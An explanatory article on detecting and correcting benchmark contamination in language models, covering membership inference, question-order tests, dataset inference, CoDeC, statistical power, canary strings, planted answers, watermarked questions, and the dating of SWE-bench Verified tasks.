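A test might have 50 easy and 50 hard questions. A model that has seen none of them solves 45 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones, for a score of 50%. If 40 of the hard questions leak and the model memorises the answers, it gets all 40 right. It also solves 45 easy questions and one of the ten remaining hard ones, so its score rises to 86%. Dropping the leaked questions leaves 46 correct answers out of 60, or 77%. This is still above 50% because dropping the leaked questions also removes most of the hard ones.

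Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose estimating what the model would have done on the leaked items. For each item, they calculate

q × r + (1 − q) × y,

where q is the probability that the item was contaminated, r is the probability that a clean model would have got it right, and y is 1 or 0 according to the actual answer. The average over all items is the corrected score. In the example, r would be about 10% for the leaked hard questions. They would contribute 4 correct answers instead of 40, bringing the score back to 50%.

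To estimate q, a developer would add a few randomly chosen test items to the training data ("spiking") and compare the model's behaviour on them with its behaviour on items left out. In simulations with the Hubble models, ten spiked examples were enough to calibrate simple estimates of q. Estimating r took many more, and an error in r directly causes an error in the corrected score.

An outside auditor can't do this, since only the developer controls the training data. It also works poorly for light contamination. The detectors that Wei and colleagues tested recognised items with 64 or more copies almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on items with a single copy.

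## Can a model's probabilities show that it was trained on a text?

A developer can plant test items in its own training data to learn how a model behaves on items it was trained on. An outside auditor has only the finished model and must use membership inference, which treats a text as possible training data if the model predicts it unusually well. But a model also predicts simple sentences and familiar phrases well in texts it was never trained on. Membership inference methods differ mainly in how they account for this.

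### Turning probabilities into a score

The simplest score is a text's average loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity that Cheng and colleagues used to measure effective cutoffs:

L(x) = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ.

As before, N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to token i. The test classifies a text x as seen if the model's loss on x is below some threshold.

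An easy text has a low loss in any model, so a second method subtracts a reference model's loss on the same text. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a third method, Min-K%, which averages the loss over only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. An unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigned very low probabilities, and a seen text should contain fewer of them.

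Here are two invented texts of ten tokens each. A lower score suggests a seen text.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | eight of 0.8, two of 0.02 | eight of 0.4, two of 0.3 |
| Average loss | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Min-20% (the two least likely tokens) | 3.91 | 1.20 |
| Reference model's average loss | 0.95 | 1.60 |
| Loss minus reference loss | +0.01 | −0.63 |

The average loss cannot separate the two texts, but both of the other methods pick out B. They could still be wrong. B may be an unseen text on a subject that the target model's training data covers better than the reference model's does. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% also tends to flag unseen texts made up of common words.

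The methods need different kinds of access:

| Method | Score | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | L(x) | The probability of every token in a text the auditor supplies |
| Reference model | L(x) − L_ref(x) | The same from a second model, trained on similar data without the text |
| Zlib | L(x) / compressed size of x | As for average loss, plus a standard compression program |
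| Neighbourhood | L(x) − average loss of slightly altered copies | As for average loss, for every altered copy |
| Min-K% | Average of −ln pᵢ over the K% least likely tokens | As for average loss |
| Min-K%++ | Min-K% with normalised probabilities | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position |

Min-K%++ needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which closed models generally do not provide. None of these methods works directly with a service that returns only text.

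### Test sets that a calendar can solve

To test such a method, researchers need texts that the model has seen and texts that it has not. They often report the AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 means guessing. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that such averages don't show whether a method can identify any seen text with confidence. They recommended reporting the share of seen texts that the method identifies while wrongly flagging very few unseen ones, for example 0.1%.

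The 2023 paper that introduced Min-K% also introduced a test set called WikiMIA. Its seen texts came from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its unseen texts came from pages about events in 2023 or later. A model trained between those dates could not have seen the second group. But a reader can often date a page about an event from its text, and so can often tell the two groups apart by date alone.

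Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that don't use the model. One extracts every date in a text and labels the text as seen if the latest date is before 2023. It identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's seen texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. The best published method, Min-K%++, which does use the model, had identified 43.2%. A classifier that only counts words identified 94.7%.

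The date extractor relies on the same reasoning used to set a text's earliest possible date. That reasoning helps to date a test item, but it spoils a test of membership inference.

Das and colleagues beat the best published result on all eight test sets they examined. In two of the eight, the main problem was how researchers had collected the texts rather than their dates. These are four of the others:

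| Test set | Seen texts | Unseen texts | Measure | Best method using the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Before 2017 | From 2023 | Caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Older books | Books first published from 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers before March 2023 | March 2023 | Caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
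| arXiv, month against month | February 2023 | March 2023 | Caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For the third set, Das and colleagues classified a paper as seen if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, and this rule produced no false positives. Narrowing the gap between seen and unseen papers to one month removed most of the difference between them, but papers from March 2023 were still about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a file label from a conference with a March deadline.

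These results show that success on such a test set is not evidence that a method detects anything other than dates, though they do not prove that the published methods were picking up dates. Such test sets are still in use. *Gap-K%* (2026), which introduces a newer method, uses WikiMIA as one of its two test sets.

### What remains when the dates match

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, avoided the date gap by using Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The Pile's creators had set aside a test portion, which supplied the unseen texts. These are the AUCs for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters:

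| Source | Loss | Reference model | Min-K% | Zlib | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.520 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.530 | 0.521 | 0.519 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.660 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.521 | 0.515 | 0.511 |

Outside GitHub, the methods did little better than guessing. The reference-model method did best overall, but Duan and colleagues had tried several reference models, and most gave poor results.

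They offer two main explanations. First, a language model usually goes through its enormous training data only about once, so any single text leaves only a faint trace. The methods worked better on other models that had made more passes over the same data. Second, unseen texts share a lot of wording with seen ones. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia texts also appeared in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in the unseen GitHub texts.

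Duan and colleagues also changed a few tokens in texts the model had been trained on. The methods then classified the edited texts as unseen, often more firmly than they classified texts that were in fact unseen. So an auditor using these methods would probably miss many semantic duplicates.

Even the Pile's test portion isn't a perfect comparison, because removing duplicates can change the seen and unseen texts in different ways. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that word counts alone can separate seen from unseen texts with an AUC of up to 0.86 on some versions of Duan and colleagues' test set. For their own test, they take a copy of the model saved partway through training, and treat texts used before that point as seen and texts used after it as unseen. Because developers shuffle the training data, the two groups should not differ in date, topic or style.

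Classifiers that ignored the model could not tell the training texts from the others, with AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published methods for detecting training texts, tested on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, got AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

The six methods did not include comparison with a reference model. Wang and colleagues also mention a method that has succeeded on pretraining data, but it takes much more computation because it requires training many reference models. Their results concern texts that the models had trained on only once. Popular benchmarks may appear many more times in training data, and in the Hubble experiments, items were easy to recognise when the training data contained many copies of them.

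### Why a low loss is not proof

Suppose an auditor finds that a model gives a test item a very low loss, and accuses the developer of training on that item. To judge the accusation, we need to know how often a model that had never seen the item would give it a loss this low. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that most attempts to prove that a model was trained on particular data fail because they cannot establish this false-positive rate.

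One could measure the false positive rate by retraining the model many times without the item, but only the developer could do that, and it would be enormously expensive. The alternative is to check how often the method flags comparable texts that the model has not seen. Outsiders usually know that a text is unseen only because it appeared after the training cutoff, so it differs from the suspect item in date and possibly in much else.

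Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that when membership inference methods correctly identify a text as seen in training, they often also flag similar texts that the model never saw. A developer accused in court could therefore discredit the auditor by showing how often the method makes this mistake. When a method flags a benchmark problem, the model might have trained on a different problem of the same kind.

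*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds a procedure to existing methods to limit the expected share of flagged texts that the model was not trained on. This guarantee presumably still depends on having suitable unseen texts for calibration.

The false-positive argument leaves room for a sound test if someone chose the text at random before publishing it. For example, a benchmark's author could write 1,000 interchangeable versions of an item and publish one of them, chosen by lot. If the model has not trained on the published version, each version has the same chance of getting the lowest loss. The published one will then rank first with a probability of 1 in 1,000. In general, if there are n versions and the auditor raises the alarm when the published one is among the best k,

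false-positive rate = k/n.

This holds no matter how the developer trained the model. Planted random strings and watermarked texts work on this principle. By the same argument, verbatim recall of a long text is evidence that the model was trained on it.

### The order of the questions

Few benchmarks have 1,000 versions of their items, but most list their questions in an arbitrary order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model gives the published order with the probabilities it gives other orders. Every order contains the same questions, so neither their dates nor their difficulty can explain a higher probability for the published one.

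The basic test has three steps:

1. Join the questions in their published order and calculate the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence.
2. Shuffle the questions m times and do the same for each shuffled sequence.
3. Count the shuffled sequences with a higher probability than the published one, and call this number h.

The p-value is

p = (h + 1) / (m + 1).

If the auditor makes 99 shuffles and the model assigns none of them a higher probability than the published order, the p-value is 0.01. A model that was not trained on the benchmark would produce a result this extreme at most 1% of the time.

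A much smaller p-value would require an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also split the benchmark into groups of neighbouring questions. Within each group, they compare the model's log-probability for the published order with its average for the shuffled orders. They then test whether the differences are positive on average.

They tried this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, after adding ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions each to its training data. The three sets they had added only once gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test did not detect them. For sets they had added ten times or more, the p-values were 0.00000000002 or lower. In further experiments, the threshold for detection was around four copies.

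The guarantee holds only if the questions are in arbitrary order. If they are numbered, or related questions sit next to each other, a model could assign the original order a higher probability without having seen it. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 test files. They recommend that benchmark creators shuffle their questions before release and state that they did. The AIME would fail this condition because its problems run roughly from easy to hard. Also, 30 problems are very few for this kind of statistical test.

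The test also detects contamination only if the model was trained on many questions together in the published order. It will miss single questions scattered across forums, reworded questions, and copies that a developer has reshuffled. The auditor needs access to the model's probabilities as well.

Oren and colleagues applied the test to four public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Even this result is borderline because they ran about thirty tests.

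### Adding up weak signals

A whole benchmark may reveal what a single item cannot, because weak signals from hundreds of items add up. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods based on this idea:

- LLM Dataset Inference combines several membership scores and tests whether the suspect items look more "seen" than a set of comparable unseen items.
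- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has a small language model write artificial endings for the suspect texts and uses these as the unseen set.
- CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, measures how the model's predictions for one item change when another item from the same dataset precedes it.

They ran the methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, using datasets for which they knew whether each model had trained on them. Of 335 outcomes, 201 (60%) were correct. Adding up their results by method gives the following totals, with inconclusive CoDeC scores counted as failures:

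| Method | Correct | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 | 144 | 73% |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 | 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 | 144 | 49% |

These shares depend on the mix of cases. For OLMo 2, an open model, "not trained on" was the right answer in 15 of 18 cases. LLM Dataset Inference got 12 right, so always answering "not trained on" would have done better.

Its six errors there were all false positives. It flagged the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, although OLMo 2 had trained on neither. The method compared these questions with each benchmark's test questions, which served as the unseen text. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the two sets differ in difficulty, style or construction, and that these differences caused the false positives. On texts from the Pile, where the comparison was fairer, the method classified 28 of 32 cases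 correctly.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because benchmarks are small. Its writing model, trained on 2,000 documents, produced endings that a simple text classifier could easily tell from real ones. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a model trained on far more text, correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

### CoDeC and release dates

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoDeC, which relies on the fact that examples usually help a model. If the model wasn't trained on a dataset, one sample question shows it the format and vocabulary, so it predicts the next question better. If it has memorised the dataset, the sample adds nothing new and may disrupt its recall of the memorised text.

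For each item x, they calculate

Δ(x) = average log-probability with the sample − average log-probability without it.

The contamination score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative. If the sample makes 850 of 1,000 items harder to predict, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and scores in between as ambiguous.

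In its main test, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. But to ensure that the unseen datasets were unseen, the test used ones published after the training data was collected, as WikiMIA did. The two groups also differed in kind. For Pythia, the seen sets were parts of the Pile, such as Wikipedia and arXiv, and the unseen sets included benchmarks, a computer's system log and newly digitised books.

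Other experiments provide better evidence. Training four models further on datasets they had not seen raised the scores above 90%, and dates cannot explain the increase because the datasets stayed the same. Qwen 2.5's developers deliberately trained it on GSM8K's training questions and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test questions. It scored 100% on the training questions but 27% on the test questions.

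Zawalski and colleagues also checked the scores against release dates, using problems from successive years of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They compared contests up to 2022 with those from 2023 to 2025 for two Llama models, and contests up to 2023 with those from 2024 and 2025 for three Gemma 3 models and Qwen3 8B. The median score was 5 to 15 percentage points lower for the later contests in all six models.

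This shift would be expected if the models had seen the older problems. But as in any time-split comparison, a change in the wording or layout of the problems could also shift the scores. Each model had only two or three later contests, and all six models faced much the same problems. The shift of 5 to 15 points is also smaller than the 20-point ambiguous range between 60% and 80%.

A high CoDeC score does not show which texts a model has seen, because closely related data can also produce one, as Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge. In Zarzecki and colleagues' tests on the Pile, CoDeC gave high scores to both the training and test portions, which explains most of its errors there. It is unclear why CoDeC could separate the two parts of GSM8K for Qwen 2.5, but Qwen may have trained on those questions many times.

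The scores also depend on the kind of model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because training for chat had made it poor at continuing ordinary text. Very large models tend to score low on everything. It therefore makes sense to compare several similar models on the same benchmark and look for outliers, as both teams recommend.

### How much contamination could the audit have found?

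An audit that finds nothing may mean that the benchmark is clean, or that the audit was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out what determines the difference:

- α, the share of the benchmark's items that the model has seen
- ρ, the separability, which measures how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen items
- m, the number of items tested

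They prove that detection depends on the product α × ρ × √m. If this product is close to zero, no test can detect contamination much more often than it raises false alarms.

A particular score, such as the average loss, may use only part of the available difference. Its efficacy is

e = |average for seen items − average for unseen items| / standard deviation for unseen items,

and e is never larger than ρ. If the model has seen a share α of the items, the benchmark's average score moves by α times the gap between seen and unseen items. Chance variation in that average shrinks with √m. The shift, measured in standard deviations of the average, is therefore

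α × e × √m.

For a test with 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of success (80% power), the shift must be about 2.486. The smallest share that the audit can reliably detect is then

α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m).

With an efficacy of 0.5 and 400 items, the smallest share of seen items that the audit can reliably detect is 2.486 / (0.5 × 20) ≈ 0.25, or about 100 items. If the model had seen only 40, the audit would detect the contamination about a quarter of the time. Halving the detectable share takes four times as many items.

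This approximation was unreliable for small samples. Shihab and colleagues used it to calculate how many items they would need for 80% power to detect a benchmark in which the model had seen 20% of the items. For nine combinations of model and text source that had passed their validity checks, the calculated sample sizes ranged from 14 to 72 items, but the actual power was between 1% and 74%.

The efficacies changed little between the planning data and the test data. The likely causes are that the normal distribution is a poor approximation for so few items and that the actual test was more conservative than the formula assumes, but the team did not test these separately. Simulating the actual test led to larger sample sizes, from 30 to 120 items. These gave 79% to 92% power in eight cases, and in the ninth the procedure did not recommend a size.

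Efficacy also depends on what leaked. In another experiment, Shihab and colleagues trained a small Pythia model on four copies of SQuAD reading questions, each in a different form. They measured the gap between its losses on these questions and on held-out ones, then subtracted the same gap for a model that had not been trained on the questions. The remaining difference, on a scale similar to efficacy, was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with their words shuffled. It was −0.01 for answers without questions, so the measure did not detect that kind of leak. The comparison between forms is rough because the paraphrases covered fewer questions than the other forms.

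To calculate an efficacy, an auditor needs two comparable sets of items, one that the model is known to have seen and one that it is known not to have seen. An outside auditor of a closed model usually has neither, but can still state what the audit would have detected at different assumed efficacies. For 1,000 items, the approximation gives a smallest detectable share of 31.5% if the efficacy is 0.25, 15.7% if it is 0.5, and 7.9% if it is 1.

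## What can a canary string prove?

Benchmark creators can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting randomly chosen text before they release the benchmark. The simplest version is a canary string.

A benchmark's creators can use a public string to request that developers leave a document out of their training data, or a secret one to test later whether a model trained on the document. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of criteria for rating benchmarks, scores these uses separately, with up to 15 points for an identifier or encryption in every file and up to 15 for a task that checks whether a model trained on the test.

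### Asking developers to leave a file out

The best-known public string comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, an online post, explains the idea:

1. The creators generate a long random string and put it in every task file.
2. People who write about the tasks include the string too.
3. Developers search their training data for the string and remove every document that contains it.

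Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings, so that a developer who had only heard of BIG-bench would filter out those benchmarks too.

A canary string depends on developers' cooperation. As *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out, developers have to know about the string and act on it, and one who wants to train on the test can ignore it.

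*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending, puts a canary string on every item of its unpublished test set to detect leaks. The public items don't have the string because they are used as clean text to measure how often the detection method raises a false alarm. The paper argues that if an outside developer's model reproduces the string, the private set must have leaked. But the string also appears in the benchmark's public repository, so a model could have learned it there. Reproducing a string that appeared only on the private items would be better evidence of a leak.

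### Exposure

A model can learn a string without ever outputting it, so testing for a secret string requires a more sensitive measure than checking the model's output. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced one called exposure. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of news articles and trained a model on the collection. They then compared the model's probability for this sentence with its probability for each version containing a different nine-digit number. Of the billion candidates, the model gave the planted sentence the highest probability.

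Let R be the number of strings that the creators could have drawn. List them all from most to least probable according to the model, and call the planted string's position its rank. Then

exposure = log₂ R − log₂ rank.

Suppose a benchmark's creator tosses a coin 20 times and writes down "a" or "b" each time. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings.

| Rank of the planted string | Exposure | Chance that a clean model ranks it this high |
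|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 524,288 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,048,576 | 0 | Certain |

The last column uses the k/n rule for texts chosen at random. The rule applies because the planted string was chosen by coin tosses, so it is equally likely to have any rank in a clean model. If the auditor flags a model when the exposure is at least e, where e is a whole number up to 20, the false-positive rate is 2⁻ᵉ. The calculation would not hold if the creator had picked a memorable string by hand, because a clean model might also assign it a high probability.

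A canary test also fails if an auditor tries many strings and reports only the one with the highest exposure. Out of 1,000 strings that a model has never seen, about one will reach an exposure of 10 by chance.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* adds that the string should look like noise that only a crawler is likely to read. If people quoted it on other pages, a model could learn it from those pages instead.

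Ranking a million strings takes a lot of computation, so an auditor can instead compare the planted string with a random sample of unused ones. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) uses unused random strings this way to test whether a model was pretrained on a set of documents. Oren and colleagues similarly compared a benchmark's published order with shuffled ones. All these comparisons need the model's probabilities.

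### Models that recite the BIG-bench string

When a model reproduces a long random string, an auditor does not need the model's probabilities. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings of 32 hexadecimal digits, so a model could not plausibly produce the right one by chance.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string: GPT-4 from 2023, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. A user also got it from Llama 3.1 405B in three prompts. The user had to discard an earlier attempt because the chat service had looked the string up on the web.

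If a model without web access recites a canary string, some document containing that string was in its training data. The document may have been a test file, but it could also have been a post about canary strings or, in the case of the BIG-bench string, a file from another benchmark whose own canary string includes it.

There is separate evidence that BIG-bench itself leaked into GPT-4's training data. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's 2023 report for this.

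Gemini 3 Pro is a less clear case. Dave Orr, an AI product manager at Google, confirmed that Google does not filter by canary string. It searches its training data for the contents of the tests instead, according to *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of the model. The model could therefore have learned the string from a page that discusses BIG-bench without quoting any of its questions.

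*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* calls Google's method weaker than filtering by canary string, because it may miss benchmarks that Google did not think to exclude, or a blog post with a model's reasoning on a test problem. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method is stronger, because it catches test questions even when no canary string is beside them. Each method catches pages that the other misses, and both the commenter and the review's author would use them together.

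Claude Opus 4.5's recital is harder to explain, because Anthropic's public statements seem to imply that it does filter by canary string. An exact filter would miss a page with the string broken across two lines, for example, but outsiders can't tell whether anything like that happened.

### Why silence proves little

A model that cannot produce the string may still have trained on the test. People who post a question on a forum rarely copy the string from the top of the file, so a developer who removes every document containing it will still leave these posts in the training data.

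A less careful filter might delete the string and leave the rest of the file. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) raises a similar problem for models trained on DNA. If planted sequences are easy to tell from real ones, someone can filter them out before training, and the audit will find nothing.

The model may also have seen the string too rarely to memorise it. Carlini and colleagues planted random phrases in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. When a phrase made up one in a billion training sequences, its exposure was negligible. Even after 10,000 insertions, its exposure was about 10. A translation model trained on just 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorised a phrase after four insertions. As in the Hubble experiments, copies had less effect in a larger body of text. These models were small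 by today's standards, so the numbers do not apply to current ones.

An exposure of 10 would be good evidence of training, since a clean model reaches it only about once in a thousand draws. But Smart Compose was still far from producing the phrase. In the nine-digit example, the model gave the highest probability to "0" as the first digit, although the planted number began with 2 and ranked first overall. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of planted codes in fine-tuning data, therefore compares the probabilities of different codes as well as asking the model for the right one. The comparison can reveal slight memorisation that doesn't show in the model's responses.

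A model may also refuse to answer or misunderstand the question. GPT-4o mini usually recognised the name "BIG-bench", but when a user asked about "BIG-BENCH", it described a benchmark that does not exist.

### Old benchmarks and the date of a string

*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that four widely used benchmarks, ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, have no canary, so auditors have to argue indirectly that a model trained on them. Adding canaries now would not fix this. New downloads of MMLU would contain the string, but existing web crawls and private copies would not, so a model could still train on the questions without the string.

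*Excess Separability* recommends that creators of new benchmarks also hold back a random share of the items for comparison. This is easy when the benchmark is created, but building a comparison set later takes a lot of work. The makers of GSM1k, for example, had to write new questions to match GSM8K.

A canary can also help date a model's training data. A long random string cannot have existed before the day its creators generated it, so any document that contains it must date from that day or later. A model that reproduces the string must have trained on such a document. If the model's stated cutoff is earlier than that day, some of its training data is newer than the cutoff. Creators could generate a new string every month to check developers' stated cutoffs, though this is only a proposal.

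### Planted answers

A string at the top of a file is easy to lose, so some researchers put the marker in the test items themselves. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, named their method after the dye that banks hide among banknotes to mark thieves. It has four steps:

1. Write several odd phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", and add each to a different group of questions.
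2. For each phrase, draw one of the answer options at random and record it as the correct answer to every question in the group.
3. Publish these questions mixed in with the genuine ones.
4. Later, count the phrases for which the model's most common answer is the planted one.

With K answer options, a clean model matches any one phrase with a probability of 1/K, even if it always chooses option A when unsure. For B phrases, the chance that it matches at least t of them is

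Σ C(B, i) × (1/K)ⁱ × (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = t to B.

For example, with eight phrases and ten options, the chance of at least seven matches is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or about 7 in 10 million.

They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, before and after one round of fine-tuning on the marked tests. On part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, the fine-tuned models matched seven or eight of the eight phrases, and the original models matched none or one. When only one phrase was used, two of the five original models matched it by chance. The method doesn't need probabilities from the model, so it also works on closed models.

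The main drawback is that some published answers are wrong. In the experiments, planted items replaced 10% of the test. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 91% on the published file, because a random answer is right one time in ten. The creators could add planted items instead of replacing genuine ones, but people would still have to exclude them from the score. A public list of the planted items would make that easy, but developers could also use it to delete them.

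The formula limits false accusations, but the test can still miss contamination. A developer may remove the pattern, or the model may not learn it. And since the pattern is in the answers, the test would not detect a leak of the questions alone.

### Watermarked wording

In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) have a language model reword the questions and leave the answers unchanged. Before the model chooses each token, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine a random half of its vocabulary, called the green list. The software then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. In one example, 73% of the tokens in the reworded question were green, but a reader without the key would notice nothing odd.

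To test a suspect model, the auditor gives it the reworded questions and records its most likely token at each position. For a clean model, about half of these tokens should be green. If 550 out of 1,000 independent positions were green, the p-value would be just under 0.001.

They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, adding different amounts of the marked tests. The p-value was about 0.001 when contamination had inflated the score on ARC-Easy by 5%, and close to 0.5 for clean models. They mistakenly describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean. A threshold of 0.001 means that about one in 1,000 *clean* models will fail the test. The share of failing models that are clean also depends on how common contamination is.

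The rewording hardly changed scores on ARC-Easy, and the models kept the same ranking. On a sample of 5,000 MMLU questions, one small model's score rose from 38% to 42%. It also rose when the questions were reworded without a watermark, so rewording alone can evidently change how hard a question is.

The green-list method requires the suspect model's predictions for each token and knowledge of how it divides text into tokens. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) instead proposes that a benchmark's creators write several versions of each question, publish one and keep the others secret. They then test whether the model finds the published versions more predictable. When 2 billion tokens of training text included four copies of each item, the green-list method found no significant evidence of contamination on two benchmarks (p = 0.61 and 0.13), while STAMP detected it.

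However, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, found that STAMP can flag clean models more often than its stated error rate allows. Their own method needs only a model's written output. They draw 250 random pairs of common words as a secret key and have GPT-5 edit the benchmark's questions so that the words in each pair appear together more often. To test a model, they ask it for 20,000 new quiz questions and check whether the paired words appear together unusually often.

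The error guarantee again comes from the random draw. Suppose 2% of all possible word pairs pass the threshold for appearing "unusually often". A random key of 250 pairs would then contain about five of them on average, and would contain 12 or more only about 0.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on three marked benchmarks, using five different keys for each combination. Their test detected 58 of the 60 cases at the 5% level. The green-list method detected 10 when it was also limited to the model's text. It did better with access to token predictions, and on one of the larger models it gave much lower p-values than their test.

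They also mixed the marked ARC-Challenge questions with other text. These are the median p-values for different shares of marked text in the fine-tuning data:

| Model | 100% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.265 | 0.178 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.191 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

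The two smaller models gave no significant result at 0.7%, and a test set scattered through pretraining data would make up a far smaller share of it. Huang and colleagues did not test their method on pretraining.

Their edits changed five models' scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points on MMLU and 0.4 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 1.5 and 2.4 for green-list rewording. Replacing letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, an older way to mark text, changed scores by more than 5 points. A language model judged that the light edits preserved the correct answer for 96% of the 1,000 MMLU questions, so about 40 may need correcting by hand.

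Thorough rewriting can remove any of these watermarks. They also can't reveal training on an older equivalent of a question, such as the Quora version of the AIME problem, because nobody marked that text.

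## Which method answers which question, and how can they be combined?

A search of old web pages can find an earlier version of a question that no watermark would reveal, but it can't show that a model trained on that page. The four main methods bear on different claims:

| Method | Claim it bears on | Access needed | Usable after publication? | Control of false positives | What a negative result means |
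|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attestation | Available | Web archives, crawls and other dated sources | Yes | No calculable error rate; the auditor must confirm the date and that it applies to the text | Nobody has found an older copy, but there may be one |
| Time-split evaluation | Score raised | The model's answers, its cutoff and many dated items | Yes, if there are enough items on both sides of the cutoff | Weak, because harder or less familiar new items also lower scores | The effect may be absent, too small to detect, or hidden by easier new items |
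| Membership inference | Included | Usually the model's token probabilities | Yes | Good only with comparable unseen texts or an arbitrary question order | Very little if the training data had only a few copies |
| Canary string | Included, for some document with the string | The model's output, or its probabilities for a more sensitive test | No, the creators must plant it before release | Calculable, if the string is random | Very little, because people often copy items without the string |

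Results that seem to conflict may concern different claims. A model can reproduce a canary string and still do equally well on old and new items, because the file that contained the string may not have raised its score. But if a membership test flags an item whose earliest possible date falls after the developer's last data collection, either the test or one of the dates is wrong. Since these tests often give false positives, the test is more likely to be wrong unless the model can also reproduce the item.

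### SWE-bench Verified: what the dates show

SWE-bench Verified is a useful case for combining methods because its tasks come from public code repositories with dated histories. Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. A model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The reference solution, called the gold patch, is the change the project's own programmers made. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

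Every gold patch was therefore public by 2023. The three models that OpenAI later questioned about the tasks came out in late 2025, and their stated training cutoffs all fall in that year. The question and solution for all 500 tasks were therefore available before the models' training data ended. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI, rated its contamination risk as high.

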